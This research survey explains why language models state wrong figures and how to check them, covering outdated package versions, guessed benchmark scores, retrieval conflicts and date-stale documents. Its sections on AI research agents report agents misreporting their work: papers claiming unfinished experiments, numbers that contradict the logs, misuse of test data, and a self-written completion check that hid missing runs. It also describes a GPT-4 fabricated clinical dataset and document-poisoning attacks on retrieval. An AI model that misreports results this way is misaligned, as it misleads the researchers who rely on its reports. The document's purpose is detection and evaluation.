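| GitHub Actions (automated project tasks) | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |

The same agent could use current versions in one ecosystem and versions that were years old in another. For Python and JavaScript, the agents mostly used commands that fetch the latest release and record its number. GitHub Actions has no such command, so both agents wrote version numbers from memory, such as version 4 of a component whose latest release was 7.0.1. For Java, Claude looked up versions in 24 of 30 runs and DeepSeek in 14.

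Both agents sometimes chose an older version deliberately because the latest release wouldn't run on the machine. But in real projects, agents often seem to have chosen versions well behind the latest release. According to *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026), fixing a flawed version chosen by an agent required a major upgrade in 36.8% of cases, compared with 12.9% for versions chosen by people.

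Sharma and colleagues also built a check that compares each version with the registry, blocks outdated ones and gives the agent the version to use. With this check, Claude switched to the latest release in 39 of the 42 runs where it had first chosen an older one, and DeepSeek did so in 52 of 54.

DeepSeek sometimes doubted the correct number. In 9 of 30 GitHub Actions runs, it suspected that the check's message was an attack, and in one it reasoned that "v7 doesn't exist". In a run without the check, it found that the latest release of a Java database connector was 26.7.0, the first under a new numbering scheme, but chose 9.7.0 "for predictability".

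## Benchmark scores and experimental results reported by models

A made-up benchmark score causes no error, whereas an installer stops with an error if a coding agent writes a version number that doesn't exist. Most scores are between 0 and 100, and the believable range is often narrower. Random guessing scores about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, so few scores will be much lower than that. A model from 2024 will usually beat one from 2022. A person or language model that knows this can make up a believable score for a test they have never seen.

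### Guessing a score from a description

Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, measured how accurate such guesses are. They collected 2,290 scores that research papers had reported for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They had a model describe each test, including its task, data, metric and prompting method, but leave out its name and any results. Other models then predicted the scores from these descriptions. The table shows the average error of the predictions, in points.

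| Method | Scores from 2023–2024 | Scores from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the average score | 21.4 | 23.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5 | 14.7 | 14.8 |

GPT-5's error was about a third smaller than that from always giving the average. It did equally well on the 2025 scores, which came out after its training data ended. On 79 scores from papers that had just appeared, its error was 15.0 points, compared with 25.5 for the average. So a roughly correct score is little evidence that the model memorized it.

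One test used word puzzles from a radio show. GPT-4o had solved 65% of the puzzles that callers answer live within seconds, and 6% of those that listeners get a week to solve. Predictions based only on the descriptions were 68% and 14%. The second is more than twice the true score, but the pair looks plausible because the harder puzzles have the much lower score. GPT-5 was generally much better than chance at predicting which of two versions of a test would have the higher score. A whole table of scores invented by a model could therefore look consistent.

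Experts may not notice such errors either. Seven PhD students in the field made 140 predictions from the same descriptions and were off by 19.6 points on average, barely better than the 21.7 from always guessing the mean score. The pilot was small, but people whose predictions miss by about 20 points on average are unlikely to notice a reported score that is 15 points off.

Park and colleagues also examined the 100 largest errors on tests scored by accuracy. In 34 of them, the prediction stayed too close to the score for random guessing, whereas shrinkage would pull it towards the average score. In another 32, the predictor underestimated how mistakes build up over several steps of reasoning, which would make its predictions too high. These counts don't show whether predictions lean towards the average overall.

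The test also measures how well models predict scores, whereas a user who asks for GPT-4o's score on a named benchmark gives the model a chance to recall it. Errors should therefore be smaller for famous benchmarks. For obscure ones, the model may have to predict the score, as in the test. Even a recalled score may be the wrong one. Papers often report several scores for the same model on the same benchmark, using different prompts or subsets of the questions, so a model can easily attach a real score to the wrong setup.

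### Papers written by AI agents

An agent that runs its own experiments should be able to copy the results from a file, without remembering or guessing them. Yet *MLR-Bench* (2025), which has 201 research tasks from workshops at three machine-learning conferences, found that coding agents frequently (e.g. in 80% of cases) produced "fabricated or invalidated experimental results". That figure counts cases rather than numbers and combines invented results with invalid ones, so it doesn't show how many of the numbers were made up.

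Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested newer agents in *Into the Unknown*. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. Each of nine agents attempted all 15, submitting a paper with code and logs each time, for a total of 135 submissions. GPT-6 Astra graded each submission four times against a list of conditions. To pass the integrity check, a submission had to meet every condition on honest reporting, including that its numbers could be traced to the logs.

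Only 21 submissions passed, of which 11 came from GPT-6 Astra itself, 6 from GPT-5.6 Sol and 4 from Claude Opus 5.5. The other 114 had these problems, often several at once:

| Problem | Submissions |
|---|---|
| The paper doesn't match its code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the evidence | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent didn't complete | 68 |
| The agent used held-out test data during development | 23 |
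| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
| The paper misreports baseline results | 15 |
| Results typed into the code appear as computed ones | 2 |

A submission failed if one of its numbers was contradicted, so these counts don't mean that most of the numbers were wrong. If submissions had needed to meet only 90% of the conditions, 31 would have passed instead of 21. The clearest form of invention, shown in the last row, is the rarest.

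One agent's progress report shows how a wrong figure can arise without anyone inventing it. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but its program scheduled them at only one. The agent then wrote a completion check that used the program's list instead of the original plan. The check showed 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned experiments had never run. The count was correct for the scheduled runs, but the agent took it as proof that all the planned work was complete.

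### Where the unsupported numbers came from

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) re-examined these submissions to see what kinds of errors they contained. They split the judge's 540 gradings, four per submission, into individual conditions. Combining the four gradings of each submission gave 2,376 verdicts on integrity conditions, of which 469 were failures. Submissions failed 52% of the conditions on whether the paper matched the code and 38% of those on whether numbers could be traced, but about 1% of those against typing results into the code or using other people's code. One paper reported 400 passes through the training data where the logs showed 320. Another reported ten repeats of an experiment that the agent had run nine times.

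These verdicts don't show where a wrong number came from, so the researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand:

| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | A results file gives this value for the quantity described | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value is in the files, but only for something else | 47 |
| Not found | Nothing in the files supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting, or the software extracted it wrongly | 45 |

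So 53 numbers lacked support, and 47 of them (89%) were in the agent's own files but belonged to another experiment, metric or run. The sample deliberately included extra numbers that an automatic checker had approved. After the researchers corrected for this, the share was 81%, or about four in five. These are some of their examples:

| What the paper reported | Where the value appeared |
|---|---|
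| An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | A standard deviation from a different run |
| A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The baseline method's result |
| An error of 0.144 for the control | A different arm of the experiment |
| An overhead of 1.57 times | A log line for a step that took 1.57 seconds |
| A result of 0.1000 | A configuration setting |

A wrong score can look right because an experiment really produced it. If an agent reports the baseline's fidelity as its own method's, the number is a real result for almost the same quantity, so a fallback guess isn't needed to explain it. Misattribution can also move a figure away from typical values. Some agents reported the result of a single run as the average over several, and a single run can easily be more extreme than the average. Even the six numbers that the researchers couldn't find weren't necessarily invented,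 because some came from earlier literature and others were apparently calculated during writing and never saved.

### Why finding the number proves little

Searching an agent's files for a reported number is an unreliable way to check it, because the files contain so many numbers that almost any value turns up somewhere. In the two samples that Alfaqeeh and colleagues used, this search accepted 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. The value 0.1000 in the last row of the table appeared 24 times. When the researchers created wrong numbers by slightly changing the last digits of reported ones, 88% of them also matched something.

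This is also a problem for the four-in-five result, because an invented number would usually match something by chance, and the researchers would then have labelled it "wrong source". The overhead of 1.57 looks like such a coincidence, since an agent is unlikely to have confused an overhead with the duration of a step. Some of the 47 numbers may therefore have been invented.

The researchers' own checker tries to work out whether a number belongs to the result that the paper describes. It first looks for the value in result files such as tables and logs, allowing for rounding. It then compares the words around the number in the paper, $C$, with the words that label the value in the file, $E$:

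$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}$$

If the paper's passage has eight relevant words, the label has six, and they share three, the score is $3/\sqrt{11 \times 8}$, or about 0.32. The score must be at least 0.12. The checker then repeats the search for ten nearby values, such as 0.4573 and 0.4593 for a reported 0.4583, and certifies the number only if it scores higher than all ten. It certified an entropy of 0.8749 bits because a file contained 0.87487 with the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". It did not certify 0.1000 because the best match scored only 0.11.

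Of the 85 numbers the checker certified, 78 (92%) were traceable. On submissions the researchers had set aside for a final test, it was right about 27 of 29. But it certified only about a quarter of the reported results. Of the 126 labelled results it didn't certify, 80 were also traceable, so treating them as false would have been wrong in most cases. The checker often missed a traceable number because its sentence contained several others, which diluted the word overlap, or because another entry in the files matched better.

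The comparison with nearby values also helps to judge whether coincidence explains the results. A deliberately wrong value beat all its neighbours only about 4% of the time, but 16 of the 53 unsupported numbers did. Seven of those 16 passed the whole check, and the sample deliberately over-represented numbers that passed. But nine of the other 46 also beat their neighbours, where chance would give one or two. Some of the unsupported numbers therefore probably came from the wrong entry in a file, though this doesn't show how many of the 47 did.

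The language model Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence, made the opposite trade-off. It recognised 95% of the traceable numbers but also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with the checker's 7. On 129 results that the researchers hadn't used for tuning, both methods accepted 52, of which 51 were traceable.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that agents should insert values directly from result files instead of retyping them. This would prevent copying errors, but an agent could still insert the value from the wrong run. The evidence is also limited because both people who labelled the numbers helped write the study, although they agreed on 45 of the 48 numbers that both labelled. The first labeller also relabelled 20 numbers without seeing the original labels and gave the same label 75% of the time. All the numbers come from one benchmark, so the share of misattributed figures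 could be quite different elsewhere.

### Pass rates depend on the judge

The 21 passes out of 135 depend on the verdicts of one language model. Lee and colleagues found that this judge agreed with the scientists in all 41 comments on whether a paper had achieved its goal. That supports the scientific grading, but a scientist who reads only the paper can't tell whether its numbers match the logs. The researchers also had two judges grade the same 52 submissions four times. GPT-6 Astra gave the same integrity verdict all four times for 87% of them, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 69%.

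Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 submissions using the same conditions. It passed 12 on integrity, while the official judge had passed 6. It was most lenient towards agents from Anthropic, its own developer, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. Both judges and the checker, which doesn't use a language model, found the fewest problems in OpenAI's agents. The checker certified 76% of the numbers from GPT-6 Astra and 63% of those from GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other agents.

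Claude Opus 5.5 was among those other agents, at 14%, although the judge had given it high marks for integrity. The judge applied only two or three conditions about numbers to each paper, so it may have checked the main results and missed the rest. The checker may also have missed many traceable numbers in papers with crowded sentences. Nobody has labelled enough of this agent's numbers to tell whether either explanation is right.

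### When a supervising agent checks the results

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found much more honest reporting. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, six days and $3,000 for model use, and asked the papers' original authors to review the results. In both main experiments, a supervising agent running Claude Opus 4.8 delegated work to subagents. The reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, mainly for poor choices of data and experiments.

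The researchers read the logs and found five cases in which subagents had invented or misrepresented results. The supervising agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught all five, so none reached the final papers. In one experiment, repeating the analysis on a second model seemed to reverse the main finding until the agent rechecked the statistics and found an error. The researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their conclusions more attractive.

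In *Into the Unknown*, the same Claude Opus 4.8 failed the integrity check on all 15 submissions, and 12 of them contained numbers that contradicted the evidence. The supervision may explain part of the difference. Lee and colleagues also had agents review their own work in up to five rounds, but in 58 of the 64 runs they examined by hand, agents accepted weak checks as proof that the work was complete or satisfactory. An agent may be better at finding errors in a subagent's report than in its own.

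The standards also differed, because Kirgis and colleagues were looking for deception, whereas the judge in *Into the Unknown* failed a paper for any contradicted number, including an honest copying mistake. "All five" covers only the misattributed numbers that the researchers noticed. Any that both they and the supervising agent overlooked would still be in the paper but not in the count. The study consisted of five runs on two research questions, too few to estimate how often a supervising agent would miss a misattributed number.

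## Which plausible errors pass unnoticed, and which checks catch them

A supervising agent probably overlooks mainly the wrong numbers that look right, as does a colleague or editor who reads a chatbot's answer before passing it on. If these reviewers remove absurd figures but miss believable ones, the errors that reach everyone else will look plausible, even if the model makes absurd errors just as often.

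### What a check leaves behind

Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 50 near the truth and 50 far from it. If readers catch 20% of the near errors and 90% of the far ones, 40 near errors and 5 far ones go unnoticed. Near errors then make up 89% of the unnoticed errors, compared with 50% of all the errors the model made.

In general, if readers catch a share $c_n$ of near errors and $c_f$ of far ones, they multiply the ratio of near to far errors by

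$$\frac{1-c_n}{1-c_f}$$

which is 0.8/0.1 = 8 in this example. If a second group of readers with the same success rates checks what is left, the ratio rises to 64 to 1, and more than 98% of the remaining errors are near the truth.

Readers usually don't know the true value, so they compare a figure with what is normal and accept typical ones, whether or not they are close to the truth. Suppose two graphics cards each have 20 GB of memory, and a chatbot says one has 16 GB and the other has 23 GB. Someone who knows the common memory sizes will accept 16 GB and question 23 GB, even though 23 GB is closer.

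This kind of selection could explain much of why chatbots' wrong figures seem believable. Published examples don't settle whether it does, because absurd answers also make news. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) cites headlines about Google's AI summary telling people to eat rocks.

Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the questions in advance and scoring every answer, believable or not. Fortuna and Bertalanič did this with Fermi problems, and Riccio and colleagues did it with calories. Both studies found a pull toward the middle, which selection by readers can't explain because no reader had removed the absurd answers. Those studies asked for estimates, but Crane and colleagues also found this pull when they asked Claude to recall GDP growth.

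Some of the selection can also happen in the model, as when GPT-4o gave no share price for many small companies. Raters who prefer typical answers during post-training also select, but their choices change the model itself, so their preference would be a cause of plausibility bias rather than an alternative explanation for it.

### How closely people look

The catch rates of 20% and 90% are made up. To measure real ones, researchers could show people figures that are wrong by different amounts and count how many they question. The same experiment could test whether people trust precise figures more. A price of $1,499 may seem looked up, while "about $1,500" reads like an estimate.

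A fake clinical trial from 2023 gives some idea of how closely people have to look at data. Researchers used GPT-4 and a tool that runs Python code to make up results comparing two eye operations. The data wrongly indicated that one operation was better, according to AiScholar's *ChatGPT generates fake data set to support scientific hypothesis* (2023), a repost of a *Nature* news report. A real trial with 77 participants had found similar results for both operations up to two years after surgery.

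The biostatisticians Jack Wilkinson and Zewen Lu checked the fake data at *Nature*'s request. They found inconsistencies only after a thorough examination, according to Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian research magazine. Some names didn't match the patient's sex, expected correlations were missing, and the ages clustered suspiciously. Wilkinson said it seemed quite easy to create data that were "at least superficially plausible".

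A blog post, *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn't recognized by forensic experts?*, called the news coverage misleading and argued that a credible dataset is much harder to make. Both can be right, because data that satisfy a casual reader may still fail a statistician's tests.

### Digit and consistency tests

A later study measured how well such tests work. Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, had GPT-4o make up 12 datasets for three fictional eye studies. They ran 304 tests on the data, and 103 of them (34%) found signs of fabrication. These are the ones they singled out:

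| Sign of fabrication | Number found |
|---|---|
| Names that don't match the patient's gender | 12 |
| First visits at weekends | 12 |
| Almost no correlation between study variables | 12 |
| Wrongly calculated ages | 9 |
| Repetitive patterns in last digits | 7 |
| Suspicious distribution shapes | 6 |
| Lack of uniformity | 4 |

The 45 signs in the first four rows come from comparing an entry with another entry or with a calendar. Each entry can look fine by itself. For example, a visit dated 9 November 2024 looks ordinary unless someone checks the day of the week and sees that it was a Saturday.

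A last-digit test relies on the fact that, in many kinds of measurement, each final digit should appear about equally often. It adds up the differences between the observed counts $O_d$ and the expected count $E$:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{d=0}^{9} \frac{(O_d - E)^2}{E}$$

Suppose a dataset has 300 ages, so each last digit should appear about 30 times. If 7 and 8 appear 50 times each and the other digits 25 times each, the chi-squared statistic is 33.3. Chance alone would produce a value above 16.9 only about 5% of the time, so these ages are suspicious. With the same proportions in 60 ages, the statistic is only 6.7, which isn't unusual. The test therefore needs a lot of data, and it can't check a single price or benchmark score. It can also raise false alarms, because real shop prices often end in 9.

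The researchers then used what they had learned to write detailed instructions for a custom version of GPT-4o, which made 12 new datasets. This time only 14 of 304 tests (4.6%) showed signs of fabrication, and four of the datasets passed as authentic. If each test wrongly flagged real data 5% of the time, 304 tests on real data would produce about 15 false alarms, so these 14 results may be little evidence of fabrication.

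These instructions were for deliberate fraud, so the first result is a better guide to figures that a model invents without anyone intending it. A detailed prompt can improve those figures as well. *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets* found that GPT-4o's data closely matched a real dataset when the prompt included statistics describing that dataset.

Recomputing a model's arithmetic is another consistency test. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, had models with web search estimate American economic indicators every hour before the official release. They repeated 652 calculations from GPT-5's explanations and found that 93.4% were correct to within 2%.

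One of their examples shows that correct arithmetic can still produce a wrong figure. GPT-5 started from a first-quarter GDP of $24,066 billion and an annual growth rate of 1.3%. It raised GDP by the full 1.3% to get $24,379 billion for the second quarter, adding a whole year's growth in one quarter. A quarter's growth at that rate gives about $24,144 billion. The model then cut its estimate "modestly" to $24,050 billion, which is below the first-quarter figure and implies that the economy shrank.

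When an explanation contained both a checked calculation and a forecast, the two differed in 69.5% of cases. Many of these differences had a stated reason, such as conditions expected in the period ahead. Still, a reader who checks only the calculation may not be checking the number the model gives as its forecast.

### Asking again

A cheap check for a single figure is to put the question to the model several times, which exposed DeepSeek-V3's guesses at Adam Kalai's birthday. How well this works depends on how many likely values there are. The table uses three independent answers for each case:

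| Case | Chance that all three answers match |
|---|---|
| A guess spread evenly over 100 prices | 0.01% |
| A guess from the earlier distribution of memory sizes | about 10% |
| An outdated price that the model gives 91% of the time | about 75% |

Repeating the question therefore works well for exposing guesses about exact prices, less well for memory sizes and poorly for outdated figures. Keeping only consistent answers also raises the share of typical ones. In the second row, 16 GB makes up 40% of single guesses but 67% of the guesses that match three times.

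All these chances assume that the program samples its answers. Rewording the question can reveal more errors, especially outdated figures, which abstention training may also miss. Some models in the test of Vietnamese addresses gave the old province until the question included a recent date.

### Asking for a range

A model can also state how uncertain it is, for example by giving a range that should contain the true value 99% of the time. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) tested such ranges in *LLMs are Overconfident* with FermiEval, a set of questions from the Science Olympiad, a school competition. One question is how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania (about $10^{13}$). Each answer is a power of ten, so a range only had to include the right order of magnitude.

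On average, the models' 99% ranges contained the answer about 65% of the time. The detailed results for GPT-4o-mini show that asking for more certainty barely helped:

| Certainty requested | Stated ranges that held the answer | Ranges built from token probabilities that held it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

For the last column, the researchers built each range from the probabilities that the model gave to different powers of ten, instead of asking the model for a range. They included the most likely powers until their combined probability reached the requested total. These ranges were much better, though still too narrow. Many commercial models don't provide enough probabilities to build them.

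Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model uses only part of its probability distribution each time it answers. If it uses a random slice containing 65% of that distribution, even a 99.8% range will cover only about 65%. The remedy would then be to ask for the range many times and take a very low value from the lower limits and a very high one from the upper limits. The theory fits the flat results, but the researchers introduce it as an assumption. The remedy wouldn't help if the whole distribution were centred on last year's price.

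Their more successful correction, called conformal prediction, uses questions with known answers. For each question, it measures how far the true value $y$ lies outside the model's range from $L$ to $U$:

$$s = \max(L - y,\; y - U)$$

With 500 questions and a target of 99%, the method takes the fifth-largest miss and widens every new range by that amount at both ends. If that miss is four powers of ten, a range of 1,000 to 10,000 becomes 0.1 to 100 million. The widened ranges contained the answer about as often as they should.

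The guarantee holds only if the new questions resemble the old ones, and someone asking for one price doesn't have 500 similar prices to test first. A well-calibrated range can also be too wide to be useful. Epstein and colleagues tested small models from 2024 and 2025 on estimates, so these percentages may not apply to newer models or to prices recalled from memory. Stated confidence can help rank answers even when the percentages are wrong, as it did for GPT-5's software upgrades.

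### When the supplied figure is wrong

Looking a figure up is the most direct check, and it works well when the source is right. On ClashEval's 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, years, names and places, GPT-4o answered 47% correctly without a document and 94% with one that contained the answer.

Wu and colleagues then changed the answers in the documents. In most of the numerical sets, they multiplied the true value by factors from 0.1 to 10. When a model had known the right answer but the document gave a wrong one, Claude Opus adopted the wrong one 31% of the time, GPT-4o 61% and GPT-3.5 63%. When only the document was right, these models kept their own wrong answer in only about 4% to 6% of cases.

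The further a document's value was from the model's own answer, the less often the model adopted it. One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a psychiatric drug, for treating agitation. The reference answer was 30 mg, and GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. It changed its answer to 30 mg when given the correct document and to 45 mg when given an altered one, but kept 20 mg when the value in the document was 3, 12 or 300 mg.

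The models often rejected a gross error but accepted a moderate one that looked normal, such as 45 mg. The moderate error could be more dangerous because a nurse or patient might also accept it.

Absurd values sometimes got through too. In one printed example, the benchmark's unaltered reference answer for the Olympic record in 10,000-metre speed skating is 49.45 seconds, which would require a speed of about 730 km/h. GPT-4o accepted a document that gave a time of just over eight minutes, which is less absurd than the reference answer.

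Models were also less likely to adopt a document's value when they had given their own answer a high probability. Wu and colleagues used this to build a correction that compares the model's confidence with and without the document. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, but the rate at which the model wrongly kept its own answer rose from 2.1% to 8.5%. The test contained far more wrong documents than an ordinary search would return, so the correction may help less in practice. It could also cause errors with prices, because a model that is confident about an old price could reject the new one.

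Supplying more documents had a similar drawback. With four extra documents, GPT-4o adopted a wrong value over its own correct one 38% of the time instead of 58%. But when the first document was right, Claude Opus's accuracy fell from 94% to 84%.

These models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle conflicts better. For software versions, a program can avoid the conflict by comparing the answer with an official registry.

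### When the supplied figure is old

An outdated document is harder to recognise than an altered one, because its contents were once true and often come from a reputable source. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules had changed, across medicine, law, software and online platform policies. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly on its own, then gave the model a document with the old answer.

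On medical questions, giving the models one outdated document changed 30% of Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers and 37% of Qwen2.5-7B's. These rates rose to 66% and 75% when the prompt also instructed the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge. With this instruction, the rates ranged from 17% to 91% across four models and four subjects. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, changed 74 of 83 correct medical answers after receiving an outdated document.

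The result is bad news for the common practice of giving chatbots a standing instruction to rely on retrieved text. This can keep a model from inventing figures, but it also gives an old page more influence over the answer.

The researchers next tested whether dates would help. In each of 50 cases, they showed a model an old document twice, changing only the date on which the model had to answer. The document was still valid on the earlier date but not the later one. The table shows how much less often the models gave the old answer after it had expired, in percentage points. A perfect score is 100.

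| Model | Dates only | Expiry stated in a sentence | Expiry stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

Dates alone had little effect, even on the large models. This makes some sense, since an old document can still be right, and its date doesn't show when the rule changed. When the prompt stated when the old advice stopped applying, the large models almost always switched to the new advice.

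If prices work the same way, "$499 until 1 March 2026" would be much more useful to a model than "$499, published in 2024". The study didn't test prices or figures in general, and old prices may be even harder to spot than old advice. A former price is usually close to the current one, and in ClashEval models were more likely to adopt values close to their own. If the model has also learned the old price, the page matches its memory, so there is no conflict to notice.

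Ahmed and colleagues also tried ranking newer documents higher before the model saw them. With accurate dates, this reduced the share of answers that changed by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. It helped little when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push the outdated document to the top.

### What a new publication changes

Search can quickly update a model's answer when the new figure is prominent. Before the American government published the unemployment rate for March 2026, GPT-5's hourly estimates clustered between 4.40% and 4.45%. The official rate was 4.30%, and within a day of its release the model's answers matched it. Its estimates of first-quarter GDP growth shifted similarly, from 2.1–2.3% to the official 2.0%.

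Zhao and colleagues used the same model, prompt and search tools throughout, so the publication is the most likely reason for the change. Before it, there was no official figure to find, so the earlier estimates weren't failures of recall. A reader would have had little reason to doubt them, and asking again every hour would only have seemed to confirm them, because the answers fell in a narrow band that didn't include the true value.

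This comparison covers one model and a few of the world's most widely reported figures. A small manufacturer's new price may appear on only one page, while dozens of earlier reviews still show the old price.

### What to ask of a figure

A reader can start by asking where a figure comes from. Some chatbots named the World Bank, but naming a source doesn't mean the chatbot used it. The reader has to open the page and find the figure there, which is also the best way to catch an invented one. If the chatbot can't point to a page, the figure may still be right, but the reader can't tell it from a guess.

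To tell whether a figure is outdated, a reader needs the date on which it applied, which can be much earlier than the date of the page. A review updated last week may still give the launch price. For anything that changes, it is worth searching for a later value even after finding a source that supports the first.

The page must also describe exactly the same thing, so the provenance checker for AI-written papers compares the words around a number. For a graphics card priced at $499, a reader would check that the page lists the same model with the same amount of memory, sold new and priced in the same currency. For a benchmark score, the test version, question set and prompting method should match.
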